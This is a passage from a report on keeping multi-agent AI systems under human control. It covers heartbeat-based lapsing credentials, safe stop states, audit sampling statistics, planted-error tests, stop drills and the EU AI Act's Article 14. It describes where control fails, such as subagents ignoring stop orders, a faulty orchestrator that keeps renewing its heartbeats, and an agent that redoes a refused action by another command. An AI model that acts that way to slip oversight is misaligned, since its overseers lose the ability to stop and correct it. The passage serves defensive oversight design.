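These methods are easiest to use when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a company loses this control when its agents work with those of other companies. Two common protocols for connecting agents, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request, so a supervisor can ask another company's agent to stop but can't be sure that it has.

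### Authority that lapses

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that a serious alarm immediately invalidate the credentials of every agent in the chain of delegation. But the services that accept those credentials must receive the change, and a service that doesn't check for revocation may accept an ordinary access token for another 15 to 60 minutes. A supervisor can avoid the need for a revocation order by granting authority that ends by itself, such as a lease or access that lasts only while a regular signal, called a heartbeat, continues.

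In Deochake's design, a parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. A subagent has to present a recent one whenever it uses a service, and the service checks it with a stored key and its own clock. If the parent stops, its subagents soon lose access even if no message reaches them. The longest they can continue is

$$W = W_{\max} + \Delta + \epsilon,$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the age at which a heartbeat becomes too old, $\Delta$ is the time between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ allows for differences between clocks. With Deochake's recommended settings, this is about 40 seconds. The 20 subagents could take 400 actions in that time, compared with 36,000 if they had tokens valid for an hour. In one test, all 49 agents in a four-layer hierarchy lost access within the predicted time.

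Heartbeats make a stop arrive sooner, but they don't help anyone notice the problem. An orchestrator that is doing harm can keep sending them, and Deochake assumes that separate monitoring will detect the fault and prompt someone to shut the orchestrator down. To guard against a supervisor who never notices, some of the authority has to expire unless the supervisor renews it.

A person can't renew permissions every 40 seconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many renewal requests cause fatigue, as approval prompts do. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding this with two levels of authority. The owner grants a long-lasting mandate that can't be used to act directly, and software uses that mandate to issue short-lived permissions for each cycle of work.

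The software team's reviewer might grant a four-hour mandate under which the software issues five-minute permissions to its subagents. If the reviewer withdraws the mandate, the subagents lose access within five minutes, and if the reviewer falls asleep, they lose it within about four hours. The time limits must also hold when an agent delegates. Under the rule in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent can give a subagent less time than it has, but never more.

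| | Stop by order | Authority that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Someone must notice the problem and give the order | Nobody |
| Longest delay | No fixed limit | The time left on the permission |
| If the connection fails | Agents may keep working | Agents lose access |
| Main weakness | The order comes too late or misses an agent | Healthy work stops, or automatic renewal keeps a faulty agent working |

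The two methods work best together, because an order can stop a known fault before the permission expires, and the expiry stops any agents the order did not reach.

The main drawback of heartbeats is that a service can't distinguish a lost connection from a deliberate stop. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes and allowing a grace period. With these measures, wrongful refusals fell to 0.01 percent even when the network lost a lot of traffic. But a longer grace period also gives a faulty team more time to act after a deliberate stop.

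### Safe states

A stop order that arrives in time can still do damage if it interrupts the work at a bad moment. In a safe state, the system can wait without harm growing. An agent that edits files in an isolated copy is nearly always in a safe state, but agents doing other work need a planned way to reach one.

| Work in progress | What an immediate halt could do | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
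| Converting a database to a new format | Leave records in two formats that no single version of the program can read | Pause after a complete batch |
| Flying a robot | Make it fall or drift | Retreat to a landing site |
| Buying one security and selling another to offset the risk | Leave the firm exposed to a change in price | Complete the offsetting trade |

Reaction time includes the time needed to reach a safe state. If the software team converts 1,000 invoices a minute and can pause only between batches, a batch of 500 can delay the stop by up to 30 seconds, and a batch of 10,000 by up to ten minutes. Smaller batches allow a faster stop but require more frequent saving. A pause between batches is safe only if the program can read both the old and new invoice formats.

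An agent needs to keep enough resources in reserve to retreat. A drone 600 metres from its landing site needs 60 seconds to fly back at 10 metres a second, and perhaps another 30 to land. If a headwind could halve its speed, it has to keep enough battery for 150 seconds. If the drone loses its heartbeat signal, it should use this reserve to fly home instead of cutting its motors. Recalling a swarm takes more care, since an order given in the middle of a manoeuvre can delay it or break up the formation. A swarm can therefore do better if the operator waits before giving the order, an effect called neglect benevolence.

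Letting the agents finish their work is the riskiest response, because they keep acting after someone has decided to stop them. Operators should limit this in advance, for example by allowing only trades that reduce the firm's position and only for two minutes. It is also a poor choice when the program that would finish the work is the faulty one. Knight Capital's router, for example, was trying to fill orders that were already complete.

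If a subagent's permission expires in the middle of a batch, the subagent can neither finish the conversion nor undo it. Software can prevent this by starting a batch only when enough time remains to complete it. For an emergency stop, a separate program could keep permission only to reverse an unfinished batch and release any locked files. Engineers can test this program in advance, like the backup controller in a Simplex design, and it doesn't depend on an agent that someone had reason to stop.

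Resuming a paused agent can also do harm. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, a step that had paused for approval restarted from the beginning and repeated an action it had taken before the pause. If that action was a payment, the customer would pay twice. Three of the other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work, so a team should check how its own framework resumes before relying on pausing.

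## How can a supervisor show that its oversight still works?

A supervisor can show that its oversight works by planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them, and by running drills to time how long it takes to stop the agent and recover. A clean audit of a small sample shows that faults are not common, but it can't rule out a single action that would destroy a database. European law will require effective oversight of some AI systems, but it sets no minimum score for catching faults and no maximum time for stopping an agent.

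### What a sample can show

The software team's reviewer reads 12 of every 600 actions, or 2 percent. If each action has the same chance $p$ of being in the sample and $k$ of the actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A reviewer who reads 2 percent of actions at random has a 64 percent chance of reading at least one bad action if there are fifty, but only a 2 percent chance if there is one. To have a 95 percent chance of reading that one action, the reviewer would have to read 95 percent of all actions.

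The formula assumes that the software picks each action independently. If it picks whole sessions and all fifty bad actions are in the same session, the chance of catching at least one falls back to 2 percent. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action they read. If they recognise only 13.6 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers recognised the planted command, the chance of catching at least one of the fifty falls from 64 to 13 percent.

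Suppose the reviewer reads $n$ random actions and finds nothing wrong. If the true fault rate is $q$, the probability of a clean sample is $(1 - q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $q \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean actions, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 percent. The table applies the rule to the team's 36,000 actions an hour.

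| Clean actions read | Fault rate is below | Faults the team could still make | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 360 an hour | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 an hour | 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.6 an hour | 42 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | one every 28 hours | about two years of full-time work |

These limits also hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only half, each limit doubles. A clean sample is evidence only about the model, instructions and tools in use at the time, so the count should start again when the team switches to a new model.

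Neither calculation protects against a rare catastrophe. If one action in a million deletes the production database, a sample of 300 actions will contain no such deletion 99.97 percent of the time. Even if the sample did include the deletion, the reviewer would find it only after the database was gone.

### Random or risk-weighted samples

A reviewer is more likely to catch serious harm if they read more of the actions that could cause it. About 288 of the team's hourly actions are irreversible. If software identifies them correctly and five seconds is enough for each, the reviewer can read all 288 and spend the other 432 reviews on a random sample of the rest. The chance of reading any given bad irreversible action then rises from 2 to 100 percent, while the chance for any other bad action falls from 2 to 1.2 percent.

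Estimating the overall fault rate then requires counting each fault in the random part about 83 times and each fault among the irreversible actions once. The random part is still worth keeping because it can reveal misclassified actions, such as a destructive script that the software treated as a routine command.

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes how the software company Dayos divides its IT requests. An agent handles 60 percent without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30 percent, and the agent isn't involved in the remaining 10 percent.

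This division is sensible, but the automatic group, which Dayos considers fully reversible, includes access requests. If the agent gives someone access by mistake, the company can withdraw it after the audit but can't take back any files that person has already copied.

### Planted errors

Airports have some of the best data on planted errors. Many use software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software added an image to about 2.9 percent of bags.

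The airport also sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of 1,184 such tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), whom Buser and colleagues cite, found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

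Screeners' scores on the planted images still predicted how well they did in the undercover tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the hidden item. Planted errors therefore seem better for identifying weak reviewers than for measuring how many real dangers reviewers catch.

Comparing reviewers fairly takes many planted errors. With about 100 images per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

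The required number grew as screeners' scores approached 90 percent and became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have improved or started to recognise old images. A software team that reuses planted errors could have the same problem.

At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, the software team's reviewer would see about 21 planted errors an hour and reach 100 in just under five hours. The reviewer might also be more alert, because bad actions would no longer be so rare. The planted actions must be harmless if approved. The team also has to record how often the reviewer refuses good actions, since a reviewer who refuses actions indiscriminately would catch planted errors too. The airport's system did not provide usable data on false alarms.

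Undercover tests in the United States gave much worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70. A sample of 70 is small, but if the tests were representative, the true detection rate was very unlikely to be above 12 percent. These results aren't directly comparable with the European ones, because the US testers tried to beat the whole checkpoint, including the pat-down.

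Testing alone did not fix the problem. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had already found similar failures in its own tests. Two years later, screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time in another round of tests. When asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that they were "in the ballpark".

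*Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), later concluded that the TSA had improved its testing but still needed to base more tests on risk and address the weaknesses they revealed. A software team should likewise decide in advance what it will do after a bad result, such as slowing the agents down until reviewers pass a new test.

### Stop and restoration drills

The team can use a stop drill to measure the reaction time instead of estimating it. It could have each of its 20 subagents write a line to a log every second as a harmless extra task. Someone then raises a false alarm without warning, and the team measures how long the last subagent takes to stop writing. The drill should include second-layer subagents, a script running in the background and a queued message, because stop orders often fail to reach them. Some drills should take place at night, when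 people respond much more slowly.

A few successful drills are also weak evidence. A stop procedure that fails a quarter of the time still has a better than 5 percent chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, the team would need about 300 successful drills in a row. It could run that many automated tests of the software steps in ten months by testing every night, but it can't drill the reviewer's response to an alarm that often. This is another reason to let a circuit breaker pause the agents before anyone answers the alarm.

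A restoration drill starts with an empty machine and the latest backup. The team measures how long it takes to get the program working again and how much recent data is missing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, accidentally deleted data from its production database. The company then discovered that its regular backups had been failing unnoticed. It recovered from a copy about six hours old that an engineer happened to have made for other work. A drill would probably have exposed the broken backups earlier. At PocketOS, the founder could have learned from a drill that the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old.

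### How often review changes the outcome

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Reviewers who rarely reject or change anything may be approving everything, and those who decide quickly may be tired or trust the agent too much. The guidance also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

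The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a share $b$ of actions is bad, and reviewers refuse a share $d$ of the bad actions and $f$ of the good ones, the override rate is

$$bd + (1 - b)f.$$

Suppose reviewers never refuse a good action. The override rate is then 0.9 percent if 1 percent of actions are bad and reviewers catch 90 percent of them, but also if 5 percent are bad and reviewers catch only 18 percent. A supervisor can tell these cases apart by planting errors to estimate $d$, the share of bad actions that reviewers catch.

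Response times are better evidence of poor review than of good review. Someone who takes two seconds to approve a request that takes 15 seconds to read can't have read it properly, but someone who takes a minute may have been answering email. The team should also check what happened after each refusal, because the agent may have done the same thing with a different command.

The table gives a result for each test that would show that oversight is only nominal.

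| Test | Result that shows nominal oversight |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers refuse bad actions about as rarely as good ones |
| Stop drill | Agents keep acting after the screen shows that they have stopped, or nobody with authority answers |
| Restoration drill | The restored program doesn't run, or the team can't afford to lose the missing data |
| Review records | Approvals are too quick for anyone to have read the requests, or refused actions happen anyway |

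### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the main legal duty on human oversight. It covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in education, employment or the administration of justice. It probably would not cover the software team's work on invoice dates.

Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

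- understand the system's limits and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation setting these dates took effect on 27 July 2026.

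There is little official guidance on agents so far. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary at this stage". The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems assess agentic systems as a whole, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports, so a provider probably can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into subagents. In November 2026, two of the Commission's advisory groups called for stronger testing and oversight of highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

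Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must catch or how quickly a stop must work, and it doesn't mention drills. Technical standards could fill in these details, but the European Commission says the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The rules for trading firms are more specific. RTS 6 requires a yearly self-assessment and alerts within five seconds.

### Can fast agents meet these duties?

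*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes control that is difficult to establish over agents. People can hardly follow agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with subagents. Someone must specify a kill switch's triggers in advance, which is often impossible when agents face new situations. Rollback needs a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

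Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight through measures that suit the system's autonomy, and it allows providers to build those measures into the system. Rate limits, circuit breakers and approval gates for irreversible actions could therefore count, even if people can't follow every action as it happens. The reviewer would still need a reliable way to notice unexpected behaviour.

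The argument about triggers is weaker. A person can press a stop button for any reason, and the designers of an automatic trigger don't have to anticipate the cause of a problem. A limit on Knight Capital's total position would have stopped its router even though nobody had foreseen the fault in the old code. But some harms can't be measured so simply, and OpenAI's staff needed weeks to recognise what their agents were doing.

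In many current systems, subagents can keep running after a stop order. An outside gate or expiring credentials can block their actions, so this is partly a fixable fault in existing products. The problem remains when the agents belong to different companies.

Article 14 refers to the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A supervisor cannot reverse an irreversible action, as the paper points out, but can override a payment or an email while it is waiting in an outbox. Oversight is much harder when an agent has to take an irreversible action immediately, and such work may be unsuitable for a fast agent.

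In its strongest criticism, the paper argues that providers must build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers (the companies that use the systems) to take, but that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the specified measures. This is debatable, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and the Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Even so, a clear duty to test oversight in actual use would be better than relying on this reading of the duty to follow instructions.

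*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Repeating the same tests every month would reveal some of that drift, but only in the situations the tests cover.

### Do the tests cost more than they save?

*Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the independence that is the main reason for using agents. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that good oversight should "cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Neither gives figures for the kind of tests described here, but a rough estimate is possible.

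| Test | Staff time per month |
|---|---|
| Writing 100 planted errors, at 10 minutes each | 17 hours |
| Reviewing them, at 33 seconds each | 1 hour |
| One stop drill with three people | 3 hours |
| A one-day restoration drill every three months | 3 hours |

That is about 24 hours a month, or $2,400 at $100 an hour. If the agents save the team 200 hours a month, the tests use up 12 percent of the saving. The tests would also pay for themselves if they lowered the monthly chance of a $200,000 loss by 1.2 percentage points. Most of the cost comes from writing the planted errors, and large companies can spread that cost over many reviewers. The European airport used two sets of about 1,000 images each for all its screeners.

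The objection is much stronger against constant review, which would take more than 50 people for the software team. The savings can also look larger than they are. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences when its agent replaced an older ticketing system, but that figure leaves out the cost of the time engineers spend on approvals and audits.

A team whose agents save it only 20 hours a month would spend more time than that on these tests. It could instead keep its agents in an isolated copy, where they can't send messages or delete shared data, and test only the isolation and the final review.
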